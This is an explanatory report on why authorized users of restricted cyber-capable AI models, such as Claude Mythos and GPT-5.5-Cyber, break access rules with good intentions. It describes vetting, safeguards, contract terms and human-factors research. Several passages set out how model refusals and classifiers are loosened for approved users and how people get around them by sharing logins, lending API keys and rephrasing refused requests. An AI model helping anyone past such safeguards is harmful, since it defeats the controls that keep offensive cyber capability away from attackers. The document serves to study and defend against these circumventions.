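# Well-intentioned policy violations by authorized users of high-risk AI systems

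## Restricted AI models, their authorized users and the rules they accept

A well-intentioned policy violation is a knowing breach of an access rule by someone who has valid access and wishes no harm. Examples include lending a login to a colleague, using the system for a personal task, passing on an output that should have stayed inside the team, and moving blocked work to another tool. The motive is usually to get work done, help somebody or save effort. The high-risk systems discussed here are restricted models, meaning AI models, or versions of them with fewer safeguards, that only approved people or organizations may use. Developers admit these authorized users through access programs that combine vetting, contract terms and technical checks.

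Programs that give authorized users access to restricted AI models became prominent only in 2026, so there is little direct evidence about how their users behave. Researchers know much more about rule-breaking in offices, hospitals and government databases, where authorized users have worked with sensitive systems for decades.

### Why developers restricted some models

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, with restrictions because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes it as the first model that the company treats as High in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, an internal scale for dangerous abilities. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions anyway (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests,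 and automated monitors moved suspicious traffic to a weaker model.

When such safeguards are strict enough to stop attackers, they also stop defenders, who make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer who wants to patch them or an intruder who wants to exploit them. OpenAI therefore started a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who prove their identity and explain their work get fewer refusals.

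In April Anthropic went further and withheld an entire model. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose system, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had comparable models, but unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview that same month.

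In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also says the company did not release the model with better filters because, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards that were strong and precise enough. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

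OpenAI opened access more widely than Anthropic, announcing in April that it would extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Since October Anthropic has offered Mythos models in all three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing's members are moving into the most restrictive tier. An independent researcher can now apply for access to a class of model that about 50 institutions had in April.

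A restricted model is not necessarily more capable than the public one. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI showed the difference with a published flaw in a popular web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write working attack code (an exploit) for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote an exploit but declined to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it. Authorized users here differ from everyone else largely in what their accounts are permitted to do, and they can easily lend that access to others.

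"High-risk" here means having dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term for a legal category that depends mostly on the area of use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or policing. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the Act even if it has no hacking ability, and hacking ability alone does not make a model high-risk. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies the term to uses such as personal legal, medical or financial advice.

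### Who the authorized users are

A developer's own employees are the first to use a restricted model. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. Contractors and outside evaluators are another group. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier permissive model, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI systems. Approved customers, the remaining group and surely the largest, range from banks and security firms to individual researchers.

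The public documents are mostly about customers. Employees' duties are set out in employment contracts and internal policies, which outsiders seldom see, so any account of the rules covers customers better than employees. Contractors are also hard to classify. A company may regard outside testers who work alongside its own team as part of that team, but Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application.

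### One request and the controls around it

Suppose an analyst at a water utility wants to know whether a newly published flaw is exploitable in the utility's billing system. She plans to ask a Claude model through the Cyber Verification Program.

Access begins with an identity check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* tells individual applicants to have a physical government photo ID ready and perhaps to take a live selfie. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number, along with details of the person who applies. Our analyst is probably not that person. An administrator adds her to the right group, with no new application to Anthropic. The check is therefore only as reliable as the administrator's judgment about who belongs in the group, and the developer can't tell from it who is using the model six months later.

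The application also sets an approved purpose, the kind of work for which the developer grants access. By default this is security work on the organization's own systems, and work for clients needs separate approval. Testing the billing system fits this purpose. But the purpose is written before the work begins, so the arrangement relies on the analyst to know it and to notice when a new task falls outside it. Software can help a little. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, the current name of Trusted Access for Cyber, reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them and, in OpenAI's coding app, until the user also turns them on. The user still has to decide whether a task warrants doing so.

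Next she logs in with a password and a second factor. The developer infers from these credentials that the right person is present, but someone else could be using them if she has lent them out. Both companies are moving toward phishing-resistant authentication, which relies on a secret that nobody can type into a fake site or copy to a colleague. A hardware security key is one example, and OpenAI already requires individual Daybreak users to own a physical key.

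Her request then reaches the model's safeguards, which consist of the model's training to refuse and of classifiers, automated filters that look for signs of abuse. The developer loosens these safeguards for approved users. OpenAI still blocks activities such as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems, but a classifier can use only the conversation and any account data the developer attaches to it. The analyst knows whether the billing server belongs to the utility or to a supplier, but the model mostly has to rely on what she says. So the looser safeguards work only if she is honest about her authority and right about where it ends. Anthropic warns that even honest users may still meet refusals for work that their tier allows.

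In return for access, Anthropic requires nearly everyone in the program to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. Its *Service Specific Terms* let it store and review inputs and outputs for the models it designates. The company keeps most customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models, out of the program until Bedrock supports human review of automated flags. However, organizations with an exemption can run internal work with no retention. OpenAI concedes that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose when a customer comes through another company's platform. Logs also record accounts, so attribution, the ability to tell from the records which person performed an action, depends on each person using only their own account.

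Finally, the model responds, perhaps with a working exploit, which the analyst might attach to a repair ticket that half the company can read or send to the firm that wrote the billing software. Once she copies the text, few of the access program's technical controls still apply to it. Contract terms still apply, and Glasswing's partners also accepted confidentiality terms, but such terms work only if she remembers them and judges correctly who may see the result.

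Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a person can steer the model, and that a fixed output such as a patch or a security alert is much safer. To reduce its dependence on the user, the company has therefore built Mythos 5 into security products whose users never prompt it. Authorized users in the ordinary sense do have direct access, and they have already passed most of the controls above, which work best against outsiders.

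### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract that organizations accept, permits "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security work. A customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need. It may not share the approved credentials with third parties. It also may not share or sell the capabilities behind those credentials without OpenAI's written consent, for example by running other people's requests while keeping the password private. If the customer learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorized use, it must tell OpenAI immediately. That duty expressly covers use for an unapproved purpose, so on a literal reading the customer must report even an employee's harmless side project.

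The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims that arise from use in breach of the addendum, and the usual caps on its liability do not apply. Government access is limited to a narrower purpose. A defense contractor may use it to support the approved mission but not for its own general corporate security, even though the two kinds of work might look much the same.

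All of this binds the organization. The analyst who uses the model may never have read the addendum, and what she knows of it depends on what her employer tells her. USAi, a US government service that gives federal agencies access to AI models, is not a restricted model, but its *Rules of Behavior* are addressed to individual users. They are responsible for every action on their accounts, may not share credentials or keys, and should expect monitoring. An employee would probably learn more from a short page in that style than from an indemnity clause.

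The addendum is also less clear than it looks about the most common case, lending a login to a coworker. Its explicit ban on sharing covers third parties, and a coworker is not obviously one. Lending a login to a colleague who has no "valid need" is a breach, but the addendum doesn't define that term. If the colleague plainly has a valid need, it is debatable whether lending the login breaches the addendum, though OpenAI's general service terms may add other restrictions.

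Anthropic is more specific about numbers and equipment. As of early December 2026, its Cyber Verification Program has these tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical work** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing (simulated attacks), exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
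| **Applicants** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| **Approved users** | No default limit for organizations; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Security requirements** | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day key replacement, company accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

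An API key lets a program use the model without anyone logging in, and because it is a string of characters, it is easy to copy. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and exclude long-lived keys. For the higher tiers, the application refers to replacing keys weekly, while the setup steps for Claude Console, Anthropic's developer interface, require administrators to turn keys off. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other activities. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government.

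In Claude Console, every administrator counts toward the user limit, and if an organization exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. For the two higher tiers, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application. An obvious workaround for an administrator who has no seat left for another specialist is to let two people share one, which the rules forbid. Small-business Team plans, by contrast, cannot split access, so Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, whether or not they do security work.

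OpenAI's Daybreak divides users in a similar way. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals, while Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development and generally accepts only organizations. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialized model, requires a further approval. OpenAI tells customers to use their access only in the organization, workspace and project named in their approval, so an approved person can break the rules by doing approved work outside them.

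### Which breaches count as well-intentioned

The standard vocabulary comes from industrial safety. In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason argued that errors and violations need separate treatment. An error is a failure of planning or execution, in which the person had the wrong plan or meant to do the right thing and did something else. A violation is a deliberate departure from practices that designers, managers or regulators consider necessary for running a hazardous system safely. Reason added that violations are not necessarily blameworthy. He classified them by whether the person intended to break the rule and whether the person intended damage. He called breaking a rule without intending to an unintended violation, and he set apart sabotage, in which the person intends both the breach and the damage. This report concerns the large category between them, in which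 people intend the breach but not the harm.

Reason had in mind reactors and similar plants, where the person who skips a step often stands near the danger. His two questions apply fairly well to AI access, but someone who lends a login to a restricted model is unlikely to be the victim of any resulting cyberattack.

Ken Guo and colleagues applied the idea to office computing in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (2011). They define a non-malicious security violation as intentional behavior that voluntarily breaks a rule and benefits the person in some way, such as by saving time, without malicious intent. The behavior may also cause damage or create a security risk, even though the person does not want that. The definition of a well-intentioned violation is similar, but it does not require the person to benefit, so it also covers someone who lends access purely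 as a favor.

Take a single rule, that only the named members of a red team may use its access, and four ways to break it:

- **Honest mistake:** an engineer means to send a colleague a link to some documentation and pastes an active API key instead.
- **Ignorance of the rule:** a new team member gives her login to someone in another department, because at her last job everyone shared the software licenses and nobody has told her that this is different.
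- **Well-intentioned violation:** an engineer knows the rule, but a colleague outside the team must test a repair tonight, so he logs in for her and goes home.
- **Malicious misuse:** an engineer sells his login to a stranger who he knows wants to break into a hospital.

The boundaries between the four categories are not sharp. Someone who suspects that a rule exists and deliberately avoids looking it up is not fully ignorant of it. An honest mistake becomes a violation if the engineer realizes what he has pasted but leaves the key active because replacing it would take all afternoon. Motives can also be mixed, as when the man who lends his login out of kindness also wants to avoid staying late. Anthropic notes that a block does not in itself indicate a violation, so running into a safeguard does not automatically put a user in any of the four categories. Deliberately getting around the block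 without authorization does break Anthropic's policy.

The four cases can look alike from outside, since each log shows valid credentials, an approved account and perhaps an unfamiliar device. An investigator may be able to recognize an extreme case from the prompts, such as an attack on a hospital, but can't use them to tell the helpful engineer from the uninformed newcomer. Asking users afterwards is also of limited use, because anyone who might lose access has reason to claim good intentions. Counts of well-intentioned violations therefore depend on what people admit in surveys and interviews, or on what an investigator concludes about their motives. The contracts mostly avoid this problem by applying regardless of motive. OpenAI requires breaches to be reported whatever their reason, and Anthropic can remove an organization for serving customers without approval even if everyone involved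 was trying to help.

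## Why people who mean well break access rules

Researchers have asked employees in energy companies, telecommunications firms and home offices why they break security rules. Many knew the rule and had some idea of the risk, but broke it because following it would have delayed their own work or someone else's, and they seldom seemed careless. Apparently nobody has yet asked users of restricted AI models the same question.

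### The compliance budget

For almost everyone outside a security department, security is a secondary task that competes with the work they are paid to do. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees expected for themselves and perceived for the organization. The paper proposes that each person has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into security rules before they start to skip them, and that managers should manage it like a financial budget.

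A person deciding whether to follow a rule first considers the burden it imposes. In her lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse divides this burden into physical and mental effort, interference with the main task (failure, delay, having to start again) and risk to the employee's own productivity. One of her examples is half an hour a day spent logging in, plus two hours a month updating passwords. The decision depends on the burden the employee feels, which may not match the measured time.

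The person weighs the benefits of complying against the burden. *Game-Theoretic Modeling and Analysis of Insider Compliance with Security Policy* (Moore, Ickes and colleagues, 2023) mentions rewards, avoiding punishment and feeling good about protecting the organization as benefits. With a restricted model, much of the benefit goes to strangers, such as a hospital that avoids an attack. An analyst may give that benefit little weight or not think of it at all.

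When the cost exceeds the benefit, the person may still comply, but doing so uses up part of the budget. These net costs accumulate, even across rules that have nothing to do with one another, and a person who has reached the limit becomes likely to skip any rule that takes effort. One can write this as an inequality. A person follows the next rule if

*S* + (*c* − *b*) ≤ *B*

where *c* is the perceived cost of following the rule, *b* is the perceived benefit, *S* is the total net cost of the rules she has already followed that day, and *B* is her budget. The inequality leaves out speed. In Moore and colleagues' summary of the theory, people who approach their limit quickly are less likely to comply, so five obstacles in one afternoon should do more damage than the same five spread over a week.

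Suppose the water utility's analyst has a budget of 10 units for the day. The numbers here are invented because nobody can reliably measure the real ones.

| Time | What the rules require | Cost | Benefit | Net cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Log in again with a hardware key after a timeout | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:00 | Move her files into the approved workspace | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
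| 11:30 | Rephrase a legitimate request that a filter refused | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 14:00 | Replace an expired API key in several scripts | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 16:30 | Make a colleague wait until tomorrow for his own access | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The colleague is a programmer who wants to check tonight that his repair stops the exploit. Making him wait would take her total to 11, so she lets him use her login. If he had asked at nine in the morning, the total would have been only 4, and she would have sent him to the administrator. Following the rule would have added no more to her total than the refusal she put up with before lunch. An investigator would probably concentrate on the rule against sharing logins, but removing any one of the earlier obstacles would have kept her within budget.

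Beautement and colleagues identified four ways to influence the decision: design, culture, monitoring and sanctions. Better design lowers *c* in the inequality, and a culture in which people care about security raises *b*. Monitoring and sanctions add an expected penalty for breaking the rule, which has the same effect as raising *b*, although people may also find monitoring a burden.

Someone who has run out of budget may give up the activity a rule applies to instead of breaking the rule. Sasse's slides describe employees who stop answering email from home, do without a company laptop, avoid working with outside organizations or eventually leave. The analyst could likewise obey every rule and give up on testing the repair. No one would record a violation, but the billing system might stay vulnerable for another day.

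This theory is difficult to refute. Moore and colleagues point out that employees don't usually weigh a rule's burdens against its benefits explicitly, and researchers can't observe the budget directly. If someone follows a burdensome rule, researchers can always conclude that she had budget left. The most testable claim is that the same person will treat the same rule differently depending on what else she has had to do that day. Testing it means following people from day to day, which the 17 interviews did not do.

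### What employees say they did

In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees from a wide range of industries to report their stress and their compliance with security policies each day for 10 workdays during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also interviewed in depth 36 professionals whom the pandemic had forced to work remotely.

In those two weeks, 67% of the participants failed to comply fully at least once, and the average rate was about one job task in 20. Because they followed the rules in the great majority of their tasks, the results fit a limited budget for compliance better than a general indifference to security.

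In 85% of the cases in which people knowingly broke a rule, they did it to do their own job better, to get something they needed, or to help others get their work done. In 3%, they wanted to cause harm. About 18% of violations came from wanting to help a coworker. People who break a rule for this reason may save themselves no effort, and presumably do it because they find it awkward to say no or sympathize with a colleague who has a deadline.

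Participants were also substantially more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stress. Sources of stress included family demands, fear of losing a job and the security policies themselves. People broke rules more often when they worried that compliance would hurt their productivity, take extra time or make them feel watched. The evidence is firmer for security demands than for family demands. Violations tended to rise on days when security competed with a participant's work more than usual, and this held in two statistical models. The link with family strain changed direction in one of them.

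The percentages all rest on self-report, so they leave out breaches that people did not know they had committed. Anyone who wanted to harm an employer would also have good reason to hide it in a survey, so the 3% figure looks like a minimum. A count of incidents also does not measure damage. Moore and colleagues note that deliberate attacks by insiders are less common than unintentional breaches but often more serious.

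The setting also matters, because the participants were using ordinary office systems at home during a pandemic. The 25 background-checked members of a red team understand the danger better than most office workers and have more to lose. But specialists may trust their own judgment about when a rule matters, and an urgent vulnerability is a stronger reason to hurry than an ordinary report. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, so 67% is not a reliable estimate of how many authorized users will break a rule in a given fortnight. The mix of motives is more likely to carry over, because wanting to finish a task or help a colleague depends little on the kind of system.

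### When compliance costs too much, or is impossible

Interviews can show how a single violation looked to the person who committed it. For *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) used 126 interviews with US and UK employees of a large energy company. They analyzed all of the interviews for problems with access control and a subset more generally. They found that employees broke the rules in three situations. The compliance budget straightforwardly explains only one of them.

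The employees could have complied but thought it would take too much time or effort. Half of them shared passwords when colleagues needed access for work and lacked permission, because changing permissions "would take ages". They expected colleagues to do the same for them. Some managers described it as normal for newcomers to a project to use someone else's credentials until the company had sorted out their own. Similarly, 53% of employees had moved sensitive data on personal, unencrypted USB drives, which were quicker to use than the encrypted ones the company issued.

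A second group could have complied but saw little point. Some believed deleting the files from a drive made the drive safe to lose, although deleted data is often easy to recover. Others thought a Windows password protected everything on a laptop. Even people who understood a policy did not always feel responsible for it. When the researchers asked what they would do about a clear breach by a colleague or visitor, the most common answer was to report the suspicion but take no direct action.

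In the remaining situation, compliance was impossible. The company's encrypted drives were too small for some files, and its network drive ran out of space. Some employees had too many passwords to memorize, so they wrote them down. The compliance budget explains little here, since a person with unlimited patience would have had the same problem. An administrator with no seat left in Anthropic's Red Team tier is in a similar position, because they cannot add another specialist that same evening without breaking the rules.

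Kirlappos and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 1,256 employees. One scenario described a team with a deadline whose members could not all open the files they needed, while new permissions took about a week. The most popular response, which 32.6% chose, was to email the restricted archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The same people rated the severity of this as four out of five. In their comments, most described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and those of breaking the policy as only possible.

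The survey deliberately offered only ways of breaking the policy, so it measured which breach people preferred, not how many would commit one. The result therefore does not mean that a third of employees would email a restricted archive. The comments are more informative. The analyst who lends her login knows that if she refuses, the repair will wait until tomorrow, whereas any harm from lending it is uncertain and would probably fall on somebody she has never met.

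*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a later paper, describes the same research from the employees' side. It analyzes 118 interviews, apparently most of the same set, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. All 118 participants knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. One had a colleague who turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked. Many of those who broke the rules had tried to take other precautions instead, which the researchers call shadow security. For example, some users of unencrypted drives wiped them immediately after copying the files.

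These improvised precautions guard against the dangers people think of. A man who lends a colleague his access to a restricted model might sit beside her and watch what she types. That would reduce the chance of misuse, but the log would still record her work as his, and he might not know that this matters. The interviewees also volunteered in response to a company newsletter and received the equivalent of $40. People with no interest in security were perhaps less likely to volunteer, so the figure of 108 out of 118 may be too high.

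### Bad days and good excuses

The compliance budget explains violations mainly by the effort it takes to follow a rule. Two other lines of research give more weight to how people feel on a particular day and what they tell themselves about the rule.

In *Cognitive-Affective Drivers of Employees' Daily Compliance with Information Security Policies* (2019), John D'Arcy and Paul Benjamin Lowry surveyed employees repeatedly instead of asking once how well they generally complied. They found that the same person's compliance varied from day to day. Employees' stable beliefs about the consequences of following or breaking the rules helped explain whether they complied, as did their mood and circumstances that day. A single questionnaire can therefore miss occasional violations, such as lending out a login, by people who usually comply.

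This fits Posey and Shoss's results about stress and the idea of accumulation. Unlike the simple inequality, it also allows for a person who faces no unusual security demands that day but breaks a rule because she slept badly or has just argued with her manager. One could defend the theory by saying that a bad mood shrinks the budget, but each such repair makes the theory harder to test. Moore and colleagues' computer model separates job stress from stress caused by security rules. In the model, high job stress alone leads people to make mistakes, while high stress from both sources leaves them with divided loyalties, and they impulsively take the easiest way out.

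Excuses come from criminology. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules and use justifications to suspend them in particular cases. They called these techniques of neutralization. Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance brought the idea to office computing in *Neutralization* (2010), which covers six techniques. An authorized user of a restricted model who shares his login might use any of them:

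- Necessity: the repair had to go out tonight.
- Higher loyalty: he could not let his team down.
- Denial of injury: she works for the same company, and nothing bad happened.
- Denial of responsibility: the administrator should have given her access last week.
- Condemning the rule-makers: whoever wrote this has never had to patch a live server.
- The ledger: he has followed every other rule all year, so he has earned an exception.

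Siponen and Vance gave employees short scenarios in which somebody breaks a security policy, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Employees who accepted justifications for breaking the policy were more likely to say they would. Expected sanctions no longer made a significant difference once the analysis included these justifications. The researchers measured stated intentions in imaginary cases, and measured justifications at the same time, so the results can't show whether people find a justification before deciding to break a rule or look for one afterwards.

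Under the explanations based on effort, stress and self-justification, typical violators are not hostile to security. If they were, they wouldn't need an excuse or bother to wipe the USB drive. The explanations differ on what would change their behavior. If effort is the main cause, most login sharing should disappear when a company cuts the approval time from a week to ten minutes. If self-justification matters more, some of it should continue, because people can still tell themselves "she works here anyway" however short the wait is. If mood matters most, violations should cluster on people's bad days even when the rules are convenient.

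Interviews can't easily settle which explanation is right, because the same sentence can support more than one. An employee who says that getting permission "would take ages" is both reporting a delay and justifying the violation. The causes probably work together. In *Predicting Employee Information Security Policy Compliance on a Daily Basis* (2019), D'Arcy and Pei-Lee Teh found that stress from security requirements was associated with frustration and fatigue, which were associated with more self-justification and less compliance. This suggests that people's readiness to excuse a violation varies, and that excuses become more persuasive on a day full of obstacles. Faster approval would then weaken the excuses as well as reduce the delay, since an engineer who can get his colleague approved in ten minutes can no longer tell himself that he had no choice.

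### What training can change

If people break rules they already understand, explaining the rules again should help only a little. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) combined the results of 95 papers on why employees comply with security policies. Moore and colleagues report its correlation between security education and training and compliance as 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that training is associated with only about 17% of the differences in compliance between people.

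Such a correlation doesn't show that training causes compliance. Companies that train their staff well may also have better tools and more attentive managers, and employees who care about security may remember more of their training. Much of the underlying research also measures what people intend to do rather than what they do. Cram and colleagues themselves judge that poor theoretical framing affects much of the literature.

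The largest recent field trial gave a much less favorable result. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, describes an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The researchers sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages meant to get people to click a link or give up a password. Employees were randomly assigned either to no training or to one of several kinds, which appeared when they fell for a message.

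Employees who received training failed simulated attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than those who did not. Having recently completed the annual security course was not significantly related to avoiding the attacks. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive version did better later, but they had chosen to complete it, so they may already have been more careful.

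The hospital trial used random assignment and recorded what people did instead of what they said, but it studied honest mistakes. Phishing training has to help people notice something in a crowded inbox, whereas an engineer who lends his login does so knowingly. The trial therefore does not directly show that training fails against deliberate breaches, although its finding that people barely look at the material should worry anyone who plans to rely on a yearly online course.

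Training also takes up some of the limited time and effort that employees have for following the rules it is supposed to support. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse argue that when policies are a burden, employees see awareness campaigns as security wasting more of their time, and begin to discount everything the security department tells them. They would prefer to fix a rule before explaining it.

Training can still correct the belief that deleted files are gone, or that a colleague's login is safe to borrow because the company already has access. It can teach users of OpenAI's trusted access what their employer means by "valid need", which they could not have worked out from the contract. It might also counter the excuses people use to justify breaking rules. In *Don't Make Excuses!* (2013), Jordan Barlow and colleagues tested messages about password policies on employees and found that messages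 aimed at common justifications reduced people's intention to break the rules as much as messages about sanctions did. This study too measured intentions in hypothetical cases. But a short discussion of what to do when a colleague needs access at nine in the evening, with the name of someone who can grant it, would at least address the decision the engineer has to make.

### The case for punishment

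Many researchers in this field are skeptical of sanctions, partly because an employer can't punish everyone when nearly everyone breaks a rule. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its principal security rules. To carry out the threat, it would have had to dismiss half of its workforce every month. Employees learn whether such threats are serious, and if a company rewards productivity while ignoring violations, they learn that it prefers productivity to compliance.

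The meta-analysis supports enforcement more than this suggests. In Moore and colleagues' table, the perceived certainty of detection has a correlation of 0.42 with compliance, practically the same as training. Severity of punishment and expectation of punishment each have a correlation of 0.32, and rewards only 0.09. The figure for detection should be taken as seriously as the one for training, and it has the same weaknesses. Careful employees may, for instance, simply assume that somebody is checking.

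Moore and colleagues argue that reducing the effort of compliance works better than increasing punishment. They rely on a correlation of −0.57 between effort and compliance, but this figure appears to cover only actual behavior, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The correlation also varied widely by region, from −0.90 in Europe to −0.27 in North America and −0.13 in the Asia-Pacific region. In North America, compliance correlated somewhat more strongly with the certainty of detection (0.34) than with effort.

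They also compared two investments in a simulated organization that already had fairly high compliance. Training that made the rules 5% less burdensome to follow cut average risk by a third, while a monitoring tool that raised the audit rate by 5% had almost no effect. But the researchers had adjusted their model so that reducing the burden would have about twice the effect of a comparable increase in punishment, so the simulation illustrates their argument but adds little independent evidence for it. Experiments by Jeffrey Jenkins, Alexandra Durcikova and Jay Nunamaker, which Moore and colleagues cite, provide better support. In those experiments, greater effort kept even people who intended to comply from doing so.

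Sanctions might also work better in an access program than in a large office. The energy company had thousands of employees and could not realistically watch them all. A team with Anthropic's Specialized Access has at most 25 named users, who have accepted that Anthropic may review what they do. Losing access to a scarce model matters to a specialist, and a developer can revoke it quickly. In the worked example, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty that the analyst values at 20 units would add 2 to the benefit of complying. Her total would fall from 11 to 9, and she would tell the programmer to wait.

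That calculation depends on her believing the one-in-ten chance. For some breaches she might well believe it, since a filter can detect an attempt to attack someone else's system. A borrowed login is harder to detect, because the log shows an approved account doing approved work. A harsher penalty would help little if she thinks nobody will find out, and the excuse that nothing bad will come of it is strongest in these cases.

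Even critics of enforcement see a place for it. Kirlappos and colleagues would first make the rules workable and then visibly punish people who abuse the trust placed in them, arguing that employees who see sanctions enforced are less likely to try the same thing. Fixing the rules first is fairer as well as more effective. Punishing the analyst for lending her login is much easier to justify if her colleague could have had his own in ten minutes than if approval takes a week.

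Whether people follow access rules also depends partly on who bears the penalty. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend the customer, so a whole team could lose access because of one engineer's favor. This shared penalty gives colleagues a reason to remind one another of the rules, and 20 of the people Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse interviewed said their coworkers' words or actions had made them behave more securely. It also gives the team a reason not to report violations.

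## Sharing accounts, keys and logins

When an analyst at a water utility lets a programmer use her login, she probably expects him to need it for only one evening. His own account is little help because Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An administrator could give him access, but not tonight. So she tells him her password and approves the login prompt on her phone. He runs his test, and the repair works.

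The loan does not end on its own. The programmer still knows the password, and his browser may still have an open session. To take back access, the analyst would have to change her password, close the session and perhaps explain herself to him, even though she has seen no sign of a problem. If she had given him an API key instead, he would probably have pasted it into a test script, which would stop working if she canceled the key. While he can use her account, the programmer has less reason to keep asking for his own, so the administrator may never learn that he needs one.

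### What a loan breaks

The developer vetted the utility and an administrator approved the analyst, but the analyst alone decided to give the programmer access. He may be suitable, since he has a real repair to test and the company that checked her background probably checked his. But she made the decision in a minute, and she may not even hear about it when he gives the password to somebody on his own team.

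His work now appears in the records as hers. If one of his requests sets off an alert, a reviewer will question the wrong person, and she will have to take the blame or admit that she lent him her account. Sharing also makes theft harder to spot. Security teams look for logins from unfamiliar devices or at odd hours, but two regular users log in from more devices and at more hours of the day than one does, so someone who steals the password is more likely to pass for one of them.

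When people share accounts, a cap of 25 or 75 users, as in Anthropic's higher tiers, limits only the number of accounts, and an unknown number of people may use them. Sharing also makes access harder to revoke. When the programmer leaves the company, the IT department closes his accounts but not the analyst's, and he still knows her password. If the analyst leaves first, closing her account breaks his tests, which gives the team a reason to keep it open.

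The damage depends partly on what she lends:

| What the analyst lends | What the log shows | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Her password, plus one approved login | Her account, perhaps on an unfamiliar device | A new password, once open sessions expire |
| An API key | The key or its project, with no person attached | Expiry or cancellation of the key |
| A hardware security key | Her account, perhaps on an unfamiliar device | Return of the key, once open sessions expire |
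| A seat at her unlocked computer | Her account on her usual device | The borrower gets up |
| A prompt that she runs for him | Her account, correctly, but not who asked | She declines the next request |

### The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known case of access to a restricted model spreading beyond approved users involved Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has confirmed very little about it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson: "We're investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview." The report concerned an outside vendor's environment, and Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. In the statement, Anthropic did not say who used the model, for how long or for what.

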